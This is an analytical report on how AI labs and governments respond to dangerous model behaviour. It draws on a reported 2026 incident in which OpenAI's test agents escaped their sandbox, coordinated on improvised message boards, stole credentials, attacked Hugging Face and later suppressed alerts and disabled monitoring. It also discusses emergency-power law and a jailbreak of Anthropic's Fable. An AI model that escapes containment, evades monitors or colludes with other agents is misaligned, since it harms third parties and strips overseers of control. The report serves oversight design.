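
At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the company's network, which staff traced to the ExploitGym agents but did not yet connect with Hugging Face. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its attacker had stolen them, and had found the address of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. The two companies realised that they were probably investigating the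 same attack, and OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

### Where the time went

The table shows the main delays and what might have shortened each one.

| Delay | Length | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| First note on the board to the May team's observations | About 2 weeks | Better monitoring |
| May observations to the July response | About 40 days | Sharing information within OpenAI |
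| June alert to taking the server offline | 8 days | A rule requiring a pause, and sharing the findings |
| First theft of Hugging Face secrets to the 19 July alert | 8 days | Faster detection |
| 19 July alert to the first halt of the tests | 5 hours 34 minutes | A faster decision to stop |
| First halt to shutting down the last known copy of the model | 10 days | A complete list of where the model was running |
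| Hugging Face's disclosure to the discovery of the link | 4 days | Sharing information between the companies |
| Discovery of the link to public disclosure | 1 day | Little |

Faster reactions would have helped most on 19 July. Responders only began to stop the tests at 17:37, although OpenAI's report describes the tests as stopping "shortly after investigating the initial alert". In the meantime, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets and took control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. Staff might have prevented most of this by pausing the tests while they investigated.

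Before the attack, sharing information mattered more than speed. The May team had about 40 days to warn the people who would later lead the response, so even a weekly report would have arrived in time. In July the responders may have been too fast. They restored the server within hours, and the tests were running again before anyone in charge understood what the agents had been doing. It might have been worth delaying the tests by a day to ask other teams about the server.

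The companies could also have shared more with each other. In its disclosure, quoted by the Californian public broadcaster KQED in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been expecting. OpenAI had just dealt with agents that took over one of its servers, so it had reason to ask whether the attacker was one of its own agents. If Hugging Face had found the server's address by 17 July, the companies might have made the connection in that first conversation. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but two days before the agents took over OpenAI's research computers.

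Stopping the model completely took much longer than stopping the tests. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything using the experimental model and its close relatives. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model. Staff then found one more version still running, and shut it down on 29 July. An overseer who orders a halt should therefore ask for proof that every copy has stopped.

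### The 30-minute rules

On 18 August, OpenAI announced new rules for alerts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company aims "to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity is surfaced" by its monitoring system. When the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If these teams "cannot conclusively determine" within a separate 30-minute period that the alert is a false positive, they "are expected to pause the activity".

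The summary of 26 August confirms that the second period starts when staff receive the page. According to the technical report, responders can end the experiment, so they don't have to wait for that period to finish. Even if everyone meets both targets, an agent could keep running for an hour after the monitors notice it, plus any time it ran before then. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page.

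In June, the on-call staff asked whether the run needed to stop. Under the second rule, they would have asked whether the alert was definitely false. They had confirmed that the agents were scanning the network, so they would have been expected to pause the run even if they thought the danger was small. On 19 July, the same rule would have led to a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

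However, the rule might not have applied on either day. It covers only the most severe alerts, and it describes alerts from OpenAI's monitors of agents' reasoning and actions. The June and July alerts came from an ordinary cybersecurity tool. OpenAI plans a single set of escalation triggers for both kinds of evidence. Until it has one, a serious warning could still come from a tool whose alerts don't start the 30-minute clock.

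The rule could also lead to disputes within the company, because the research team helps judge the alert and may want its run to continue. The word "conclusively" suggests that the run should pause if the safety team still has doubts, but OpenAI has not published a rule for disagreements. The announcement doesn't set an expiry for the pause or name a body to confirm it. The technical report includes a commitment to clarify who can pause an activity and who can approve restarting it.

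OpenAI requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. This would have covered the July tests, which included GPT-5.6 Sol. The company estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computing cost of running it. That is a large continuing expense, but monitoring also gives responders the evidence they need to end a mistaken pause quickly.

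The 20 September incident was an early test of the rules. The warning reached a person quickly this time, but the automatic stop failed, and the agent kept running for about five times the period allowed for ruling out a false alarm.

A rule triggered by an alert also depends on the alert getting through. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Staff therefore need a way to raise the alarm themselves, and OpenAI's plan includes reports from employees.

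### What the board's committee did

The Safety Advisory Group, which advises management, and the Safety and Security Committee are above the response teams. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and its job is to oversee safety and security independently of management.

In its 21 July announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it was regularly briefing the committee on its new controls and how much they slowed research. It later promised to go over its completed review with both bodies. In another version of the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the review was taking place with the committee's oversight.

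These statements show that the committee received information after the attack. OpenAI has not published when the committee first heard about the message board, or whether it knew about the June alert or the July server takeover before Hugging Face's disclosure. The technical report does not describe the committee ordering a halt or approving a restart. A board committee is too slow to stop a run at night, but if someone had told it that agents had taken over a server, it could have asked why in early July. In a clinical trial, an independent statistician takes the results directly to the monitoring board, whereas OpenAI's committee, according to OpenAI, learned about the incident from the company it was overseeing.

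### The limits of the outside investigation

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They reviewed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

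OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives it as 7 to 13 July, which matches the dates of nearly all the records that the researchers read. Both periods exclude the late-May observations and the alert of 19 July. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. METR's report therefore provides good evidence about how the agents cooperated, but little evidence about how people at OpenAI warned each other.

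After the attack, several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May. These later accounts don't show how many of the researchers had known at the time.

The investigators also could not run the experimental model or collect data from OpenAI's systems themselves, although OpenAI gave them more data when they asked. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. There was too much material to read by hand, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They acknowledge that it made mistakes and that they could not rule out deliberate deception.

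METR wants future investigators to have broader access, including the ability to run the models involved and study their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. To study escalation, investigators would also need emails, on-call records and interviews with the people who made each decision. An inquiry could then establish whether the May team sent a warning that someone ignored, or never sent one. If nobody sent a warning, staff need clearer instructions about what to report, but if a manager ignored one, they need a way to report to someone above that manager.

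### Warnings to executives, and California's lawsuit

There is some evidence that executives received warnings. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the attack to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said that no new security measures followed. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report. Marcus (2026) reproduces the article's opening paragraphs in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

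These emails were about monitoring in general, and the newspaper does not connect them with the message board. But someone who had read them and knew what the May team had seen would have had both a warning about weak monitoring and an example of what it could miss. The executives' reported answer shows how a release schedule can raise the threshold for acting, even when nobody means to hide a problem.

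OpenAI fired members of its safety team who had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation, Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. In October, three former employees published a letter answering allegations about their firings, and OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. Even if the company had good reasons, other employees may now hesitate to raise concerns or give executives bad news.

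The authorities had little power to demand an earlier warning. California's law on advanced AI gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state, but KQED found that it did not cover this incident, partly because it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. A broader law with the same deadline might not have helped much, because if the 15 days had started with the June alert, the report would have been due on 12 July, a day after the agents got into Hugging Face's servers.

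California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026), and Bonta described it as one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

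No court has ruled on these allegations. If the case goes ahead, the state could seek internal messages and testimony under oath, which might show whom the May team told and who allowed the tests to resume on 7 July.

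## Confirmation and time limits: how constitutions restrain emergency powers

OpenAI's 30-minute rule leaves open when a pause ends and who must approve a longer one. People who draft constitutions have had to settle both questions for governments. A president can send soldiers into a city within hours, while a parliament may need days to meet and debate. But the president is often also the one who gains most from acting, because an emergency brings extra powers and an excuse to call critics disloyal.

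AI companies have the same difficulty. A head of safety who can pause any run gains influence over every team that wants its run to continue, and a chief executive who takes charge in a crisis might use it to bypass the board. Governments have tried several ways to limit the problem. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) reports that nine in ten modern constitutions contain explicit emergency provisions.

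### Rome's six-month dictators

The Roman Republic normally divided its highest office between two consuls, who served for one year and could veto each other. This made it hard for anyone to become king, but it could paralyse the government in a war. In times of great danger, the Romans therefore put one man in charge as dictator, which was then a lawful office.

*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) describes how the Roman Republic appointed a dictator. The Senate proposed the appointment, and the consuls either chose someone together or drew lots to decide which of them would choose. The consul who made the choice could not name himself. Because he would be giving supreme command to someone else, he had good reason to refuse unless the danger was real.

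A Roman dictator served for at most six months and could not renew his term. He had the power of life and death, and no other official could veto his decisions. But he depended on the Senate for money and could not judge civil lawsuits or start an offensive war. The ordinary constitution also stayed in force. As van den Berge notes in *Roman Dictatorship*, the consuls and other officials formally kept their powers, so a working government was ready to take over when the dictator left.

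Roman records list 88 dictatorships between 501 and 202 BC, including 12 during Hannibal's invasion of Italy. According to Ackerman, no dictator in this period overstayed his term or named another dictator at the end of it. This record is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems, because some dictators had only ceremonial duties and accounts of the early dictatorships mix history with legend.

The office then fell out of use for 120 years, probably because Rome's wars had moved overseas, where governors with few checks on their power could handle them. Lucius Cornelius Sulla revived it in 82 BC after winning a civil war. He had himself appointed dictator with no fixed end date and used the powers against his personal enemies. Julius Caesar had himself appointed four times, the last for life.

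Both men broke the time limit, but by then they had already overcome the separation between the person who chose the dictator and the dictator himself. Sulla had an army behind him, so he did not need a consul to decide freely that Rome should have a dictator. A safety committee whose members the chief executive can dismiss would be in a similar position to the officials who faced Sulla, even if its charter said it was independent.

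Historians disagree about what restrained the earlier dictators. Van den Berge, following the legal historian Marc de Wilde, argues that the restraints were informal. Benjamin Straumann treats the dictatorship as an office subject to law, according to New Rambler Review's *The Safety of the People Is the Supreme Law*. If van den Berge is right, a company that copied the six-month rule would get only part of the protection, because it would not be copying the informal restraints that led the Romans to follow the rule.

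### Declaring an emergency without gaining from it

Ferejohn and Pasquino (2004), in *The Law of the Exception*, build a general model from the Roman case. Those who declare an emergency do not exercise the emergency powers, and those who do exercise them cannot prolong the emergency. The powers are temporary, and their holder may use them only to restore the normal order, not to change it permanently. A politician who wants more power therefore has little reason to invent an emergency.

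In an AI company, the two roles have to overlap on the first night, because the duty officer who stops a run is already managing the response. By the next morning, the company can separate them. A safety committee could decide whether the emergency continues, while an incident commander from the rota runs the response. Neither should get the paused team's computers, staff or budget.

Ackerman admires the Roman system but thinks it would not suit a modern state. Voters choose a president or prime minister partly for the ability to handle a crisis, so it would be odd to bring in somebody else "just when the going got roughest". The same objection applies to a company whose chief executive understands the AI system better than any substitute would. If the same person must both declare the emergency and manage it, protection against abuse has to come from something other than separating those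 roles.

Ferejohn and Pasquino also observe that stable democracies have largely stopped using their constitutional emergency powers. Instead, their legislatures pass ordinary statutes that give the executive special powers, and these statutes may have no end date. A company could do the same by replacing a declared pause with a permanent new approval step. The step might be sensible, but the company should have to adopt it through its normal procedure, and the affected teams should be able to object.

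### Ackerman's rising majorities

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Ackerman feared that each new attack would produce more repressive laws that would never end. He proposed a "supermajoritarian escalator", in which the share of votes needed to continue an emergency keeps rising.

The executive can act alone for one week if the legislature is in session, and for two weeks at most if it is not. The emergency then ends unless a simple majority approves it for two or three months. Another two months require 60% of the vote, the next two require 70%, and every extension after that requires 80%. After an emergency ends, the share needed to declare a new one falls on the same schedule, so a government can't escape the 80% requirement by letting one emergency lapse and declaring another the next day.

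The rising threshold gives smaller and smaller minorities a veto. Ackerman expects this to moderate the government's behaviour from the start, because a president who will need the opposition's votes in six months has reason not to mistreat its supporters now. It also helps legislators who are afraid of looking weak. They can vote for the emergency after an attack, when it would pass anyway, and oppose it later by saying they have already supported it twice.

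A government that needs its opponents' votes also has more reason to hide its mistakes from them. Opposition parties would therefore hold most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency. These committees would have immediate access to all documents. The opposition would nominate three candidates to chair each committee, and the majority would choose one of them. The committees would report to the other legislators before each vote, in secret if necessary.

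South Africa has a simpler version. Its parliament can approve an emergency for up to 21 days and then extend it by up to three months, both by simple majority. Further extensions require 60%. Poland allows only one extension, of 60 days, after an initial period of up to 90. Ackerman thinks this limit is a mistake, because a government that still faces a real danger when its legal powers run out will be tempted to break the law.

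### A pause that a board must keep renewing

Suppose an AI company has nine directors, and its head of safety pauses the training of a new model after finding signs that the model has been hiding its abilities. The company uses Ackerman's vote shares but much shorter periods. An absent director counts as a vote to resume training.

| Days of the pause | Share needed | Votes needed out of nine | Directors who can end the pause |
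|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | None | 0 | None, until the first vote |
| 4–17 | Simple majority | 5 | 5 |
| 18–31 | 60% | 6 | 4 |
| 32–45 | 70% | 7 | 3 |
| 46 onwards, in two-week steps | 80% | 8 | 2 |

Five directors who want to end the project can keep it paused for 17 days. After that, they have to persuade a colleague outside their group, then a second and a third. If a simple majority were always enough, the same five could renew the pause forever without persuading anyone else.

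Even 17 days would cost $408 million at the $1 million an hour in the earlier example, so a company might prefer periods of a few days for its largest runs. The steps also depend on the size of the board. With five directors, a simple majority and 60% both mean three votes, and 70% and 80% both mean four, so the number of votes needed rises only once.

The directors would also need their own version of Ackerman's oversight committees. Directors who voted against the pause could choose most members of a small panel with full access to the logs. Ackerman worries about an executive who exaggerates the danger, but at an AI company, the team that built the paused model usually holds the evidence and wants the pause to end. The panel therefore needs to be able to get evidence from that team as well as from the head of safety.

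### When the votes go wrong

A supermajority requirement offers little protection if one group can meet it alone. In South Africa's 1999 election, the African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats (66.5%), enough to renew an emergency without any other party. Ackerman cites this as a reason for adding steps that require larger majorities. The problem is harder for a company, because a chief executive who influences every appointment to a nine-member board could get all nine votes.

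The escalator can also end a measure that is still needed. Suppose the danger in the example is real, and each director independently has a 90% chance of recognising this at each vote. A vote that needs five directors will almost always pass, but one that needs eight will pass about 77% of the time, and four of those in a row will all pass only 36% of the time. Two directors who side with the research team could also end the pause on day 46 on their own. Ackerman's design favours a return to normal because the emergency itself threatens people's freedom, but for an AI company, returning to normal may mean running a dangerous model.

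Applying the rising threshold only to the broadest measures would reduce this risk. The board might need eight votes to keep all training stopped, but only five to keep the model off the internet. Strong new evidence, such as a second alert from a different type of monitor, could also return the threshold to a simple majority. Somebody other than the head of safety should decide whether the evidence is new.

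Other critics doubt that elaborate procedures can do what Ackerman wants. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, praise his plan as brave but describe it as one of a series of elaborate schemes for reconciling emergency measures with constitutional law. Vermeule (2011), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, argues that the plan undermines itself, because if legislators are too frightened or partisan to restrain the executive in a crisis, the same weakness will stop them from adopting the escalator or make them abandon it when it becomes inconvenient.

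This objection is weaker for rules adopted in calm periods that take effect automatically. A stop that expires unless eight directors act is harder to ignore than one that continues until somebody objects. But directors who control a company's charter may be able to amend it in an afternoon, so the charter should require more votes to change the escalator than to extend a pause.

### Deferring to the executive

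Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reject much of this approach. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that judges and legislators should mostly defer to the executive during an emergency, because it has the best information, can act quickly and can keep secrets. Judges know less about the threat, so they may block a necessary measure as easily as an abusive one.

Posner and Vermeule accept that governments make mistakes and sometimes act from bad motives, but argue that outsiders can rarely tell when this is happening and that outside intervention causes delay. They also doubt that fear always makes officials overreact, since fear can help them take a neglected danger seriously. In a later book, *The Executive Unbound*, they argue that elections and public opinion restrain presidents more effectively than law does.

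The argument is strong for the first hours of an AI incident. A director who reads a one-page summary will seldom know better than the engineers reading the logs, and the engineers shouldn't have to stop work to answer questions. The argument is weaker after that. At OpenAI, the people with the best information took more than five hours to begin stopping the tests on 19 July 2026, so expertise did not guarantee speed. Company executives also don't face voters, and customers or investors can't react to an incident they haven't been told about.

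### Breaking the rule openly

In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), Oren Gross argues that when governments stretch the law to cover each emergency, they set precedents that later governments can use in ordinary times. He proposes instead that an official who believes only an illegal act can prevent a catastrophe may commit it, but must then disclose it and ask the public for approval.

The public could approve the act by re-electing the government or through a new law that protects the official from punishment. If it refused, the official might face a lawsuit or prison. Gross expects officials to hesitate unless the danger seems very serious, because they would not know in advance whether the public would approve. The rule would stay intact because nobody would have pretended that it allowed the act.

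Ackerman replies that open lawlessness may be hard to stop once officials treat it as a virtue. They might stir up more fear to win approval and end up with permanent arbitrary power. Approval may also come too late to restrain anyone. Abraham Lincoln suspended the right to challenge detention in court in 1861, at the start of the American Civil War, and Congress did not pass a law authorising this until 1863.

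Gross's idea could still help with emergencies that a company's rules do not foresee. Suppose an engineer with no authority to stop a run sees an agent attacking a hospital, cuts the agent's power and reports this within minutes. The company should be able to approve the act afterwards without giving every engineer the authority to do the same. But while the engineer risks being fired, powerful people can often arrange their own approval. For example, directors who removed a chief executive in breach of the charter could fill empty board seats with allies and ask them to approve the removal. Confirming an executive's suspension therefore requires reviewers whom those directors did not choose.

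### How governments have used emergency provisions

At least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014, according to Bjørnskov and Voigt's *Why do governments call a state of emergency?* (2018). The paper compares these declarations with how hard each constitution made it to declare an emergency, which depends on things like who can declare one, who must approve it and what grounds are sufficient. Governments that could declare emergencies more easily did so more often after natural disasters, but not more often over political turmoil.

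This result is discouraging for anyone who relies on approval rules to prevent abuse, because easier rules made no clear difference during political turmoil, when a government has the most to gain from an emergency. Governments facing unrest may declare an emergency regardless of the rules. The study also found that countries with no emergency provisions in their constitutions declared emergencies significantly more often, but this was a simple comparison, and such countries may differ in other ways.

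Some governments break the constitutional rules on emergencies. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali examined 853 emergency declarations and judged 115 (about 13%) to be unlawful. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to violate their constitutions. Declarations were also more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. Perhaps the extra step restrained some governments but led others to skip it. An AI company that requires three signatures to extend a pause should check how often people collect all three.

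Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. From expert ratings of each country's institutions, they identified 54 cases in which democracy declined substantially or broke down. They compared these with records of declared emergencies, allowing for other influences such as economic development and inequality (summarized in their Good Authority article, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy*, 2019).

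The 75% is a relative increase, so if a democracy had a 2% chance of starting to decline in a given year, an emergency would raise that chance to 3.5%. The estimate also depends on the details of the analysis, since Lührmann and Rooney's earlier edition, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59%.

Neither figure proves that emergencies cause the decline. A war or an economic collapse could cause both the emergency and the decline, and a leader who already planned to weaken the courts might declare an emergency as the first step. The 2019 edition compares emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. Turkey shows how hard it is to separate cause from symptom. The coup attempt of 2016 was a real emergency, but President Erdoğan's government then used its emergency powers to jail more than 40,000 people and fire more than 140,000. Turkey's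 democracy had been weakening before the coup attempt, so the emergency cannot explain all of the damage.

In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz studied established democracies between 1973 and 2018 and found that democracy tended to decline after emergencies declared over man-made domestic events, but not after those declared over natural disasters. If emergency powers were harmful in themselves, we would expect some decline after earthquakes and floods too. The difference suggests that politics matters a great deal, though governments may also take narrower powers after a flood than after a riot. Abuse was less likely in countries with an independent high court and opposition parties that could investigate the government, which gives some support to Ackerman's plan for oversight committees.

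*Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict* makes a stronger attempt to isolate cause and effect, using 147 constitutions and more than 500 amendments since 1816. It predicts the strength of a country's emergency powers from how detailed its constitution is, and concludes that stronger powers give leaders an incentive to provoke international conflicts. This method works only if detailed constitutions don't affect conflict in some other way, which is difficult to establish. Still, the finding fits the concern that people will raise more groundless alarms once they know an alarm brings them power.

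All these studies may miss emergencies that a government never declares. In a comparison of five countries, the Israel Democracy Institute describes how India's government issued so many presidential orders that they amounted to undeclared rule by decree. Similarly, a manager at an AI company with strict limits on formal pauses might never order one but keep delaying a rival team's access to computers. A reviewer who counted only formal pauses would conclude that the limits were working.

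### How American emergencies became routine

In the early 1970s, a US Senate committee studied what would happen if the country ended its only known national emergency, which President Truman had declared in 1950. The committee found that there were four. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended the old emergencies and set rules for new ones.

Under the Act, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice renewing it. Congress is also supposed to meet every six months to consider a vote on whether to end it, but the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) reports that Congress has not done so consistently. A Senate committee reviewed the emergency over Iran twice in 1980, and the researchers found no public record of another such meeting until a member introduced a resolution in the 2005–2006 Congress. The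 Act sets deadlines for each stage of a vote to end an emergency, but nothing happens if Congress misses them.

The annual limit has done little more, because the president who benefits from the emergency can also renew it. The 1979 emergency over Iran was still in effect in June 2026, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. Another Iran emergency, from 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, but the president then renewed it. When an emergency over Russian uranium expired in 2013, an order from the previous year already protected the same property.

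The United States had 34 national emergencies in effect in October 2019, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019), and POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act* later counted more than 40. The reasons for renewal can be very brief. The 2024 notice in Counsel Stack's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies* extended the emergency over the 2001 terrorist attacks for its twenty-fourth year mainly "because the terrorist threat continues". In March 2026, the House of Representatives received a message renewing the emergency over trade deficits, had it read, sent it to two committees and ordered it printed (congress.wiki, *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Trade Practices*, 2026).

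Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A president therefore needs the support of only 34 of the 100 senators to keep an emergency going. Under Ackerman's escalator, a long emergency would need the support of 80 senators. By February 2025, members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and only one had become law.

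Reformers want national emergencies to lapse unless Congress approves them. The ARTICLE ONE Act, which a Senate committee backed in 2019 with bipartisan support, would end an emergency after 30 days without approval. One proposal would have government orders to shut down AI models expire after the same period. Rep. Roy's office's *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026) is a more recent version of the act. A 2025 House bill on govinfo would allow 20 days but count only days when Congress is sitting, so a long recess would prolong the emergency. An AI company should count every hour toward its time limit, because otherwise directors who wanted a longer pause could get one by failing to meet.

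## Government orders to shut down a model

Governments have begun to use emergency powers on AI models. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that customers were already using. The department had no power designed for this, so it used an export control power that required no vote or hearing and had no end date.

### From launch to shutdown in three days

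Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the company described Fable as about as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had announced in April and thought too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release. Fable had safeguards to stop people from using it for dangerous work in cybersecurity or biology. A small number of trusted organisations could use Mythos 5, a version without the strict safeguards.

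Amazon researchers soon found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials about it, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fortune (2026) reports that Jassy did so the same day. Bessent was leading the government's response to Mythos, largely because cyberattacks with such a model could threaten the global financial system.

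Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, citing a "national security threat" without further details. The formal order arrived at 5:21 pm, almost three hours after that deadline, although some later accounts say the order set the 90-minute limit.

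The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 pm.

After two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick wrote on 26 June that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved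 American organisations.

Mythos returned first, even though it had fewer safeguards, because the government could choose who used it. Anthropic had a list of trusted organisations before the order. If Lutnick had exempted those organisations in the first letter, companies that defend critical infrastructure could have kept a tool for finding flaws in their own systems.

### How an "is informed" letter works

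The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of civilian technology that could have military uses. It usually regulates through published rules and lists. It can act faster with an "is informed" letter, in which it privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports, effective immediately. The bureau has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

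Export control law also exempts these decisions from the usual public comment requirements and from ordinary judicial review. A company that ignores the letter risks criminal and civil penalties. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Fable letter was to stay in force until the bureau revised or withdrew it.

Lutnick cited two legal authorities. One is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other is a military intelligence regulation, which lets the department send a letter when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Officials review licence applications under this regulation with a presumption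 of denial, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* (2025).

The letter reached far beyond the countries listed in the regulation. It would have stopped a nurse in Canada from using Fable because of a risk involving Chinese or Russian spies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also notes that Lutnick did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

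Another legal question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer but not the model's weights. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau told companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

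The department could reply that a foreign laboratory might copy a model's abilities by training its own model on thousands of the original's answers. The Harvard essay finds this unconvincing, because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude ordinary compiled software, which people can also reverse engineer with enough effort. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, however, finds the legal framework plausible on its face in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, since answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack might count as controlled technology. But he thinks a ban on all foreign access would be justified only if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was in dispute. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

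Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reports. Applications for export licences, by contrast, go to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Four members of Congress, two from each party, had already asked whether the 2018 law required consultation and public notice before the department could control an emerging technology. In their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked who would decide when to restore access, and by what criteria.

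This lack of checks matters less when the bureau delays a shipment of chips to one buyer. With Fable, the same procedure cut off a service that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The letter could also have slowed the repair, because it denied model access to some of the engineers who might have strengthened the safeguards.

### What officials and Anthropic disagreed about

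According to officials, Anthropic left the government no choice. David Sacks, a White House adviser who previously led its AI policy, wrote that a trusted partner of both the company and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated the jailbreak. He described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and wrote that officials acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "refused" to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Business Recorder reports. Another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

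Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, which essentially meant asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration that found a few simple, already known vulnerabilities, and determined that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Before the launch, the company had worked with the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

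More than 100 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter making an argument similar to Anthropic's, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). The Cato Institute notes that Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said this kind of information was far more valuable to defenders than to attackers. But Amazon's findings were not public, so many of these experts may have been relying on Anthropic's description of them.

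Both sides could have been partly right. The vulnerabilities in the demonstration may have been minor, as Anthropic said, while officials reasonably feared that the same method would work for more dangerous tasks. The safeguards were the main barrier between Fable's users and the abilities Anthropic had kept from the public in April, and Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak.

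The main question was therefore how far the method generalised. An independent evaluator could have tried it on harder tasks, such as writing a working attack on well-defended software, and then given the same tasks to rival models. The Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already had an agreement to test Anthropic's models. When members of Congress asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to this centre and said the government assesses the risks of advanced models independently. He did not say what the centre had found about Fable.

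The dispute over whether Anthropic "refused" to help is also hard to settle. If the company's source is right about the 1 pm call, Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw a product without knowing what was wrong with it. But officials may have told the company more during their earlier conversations that day.

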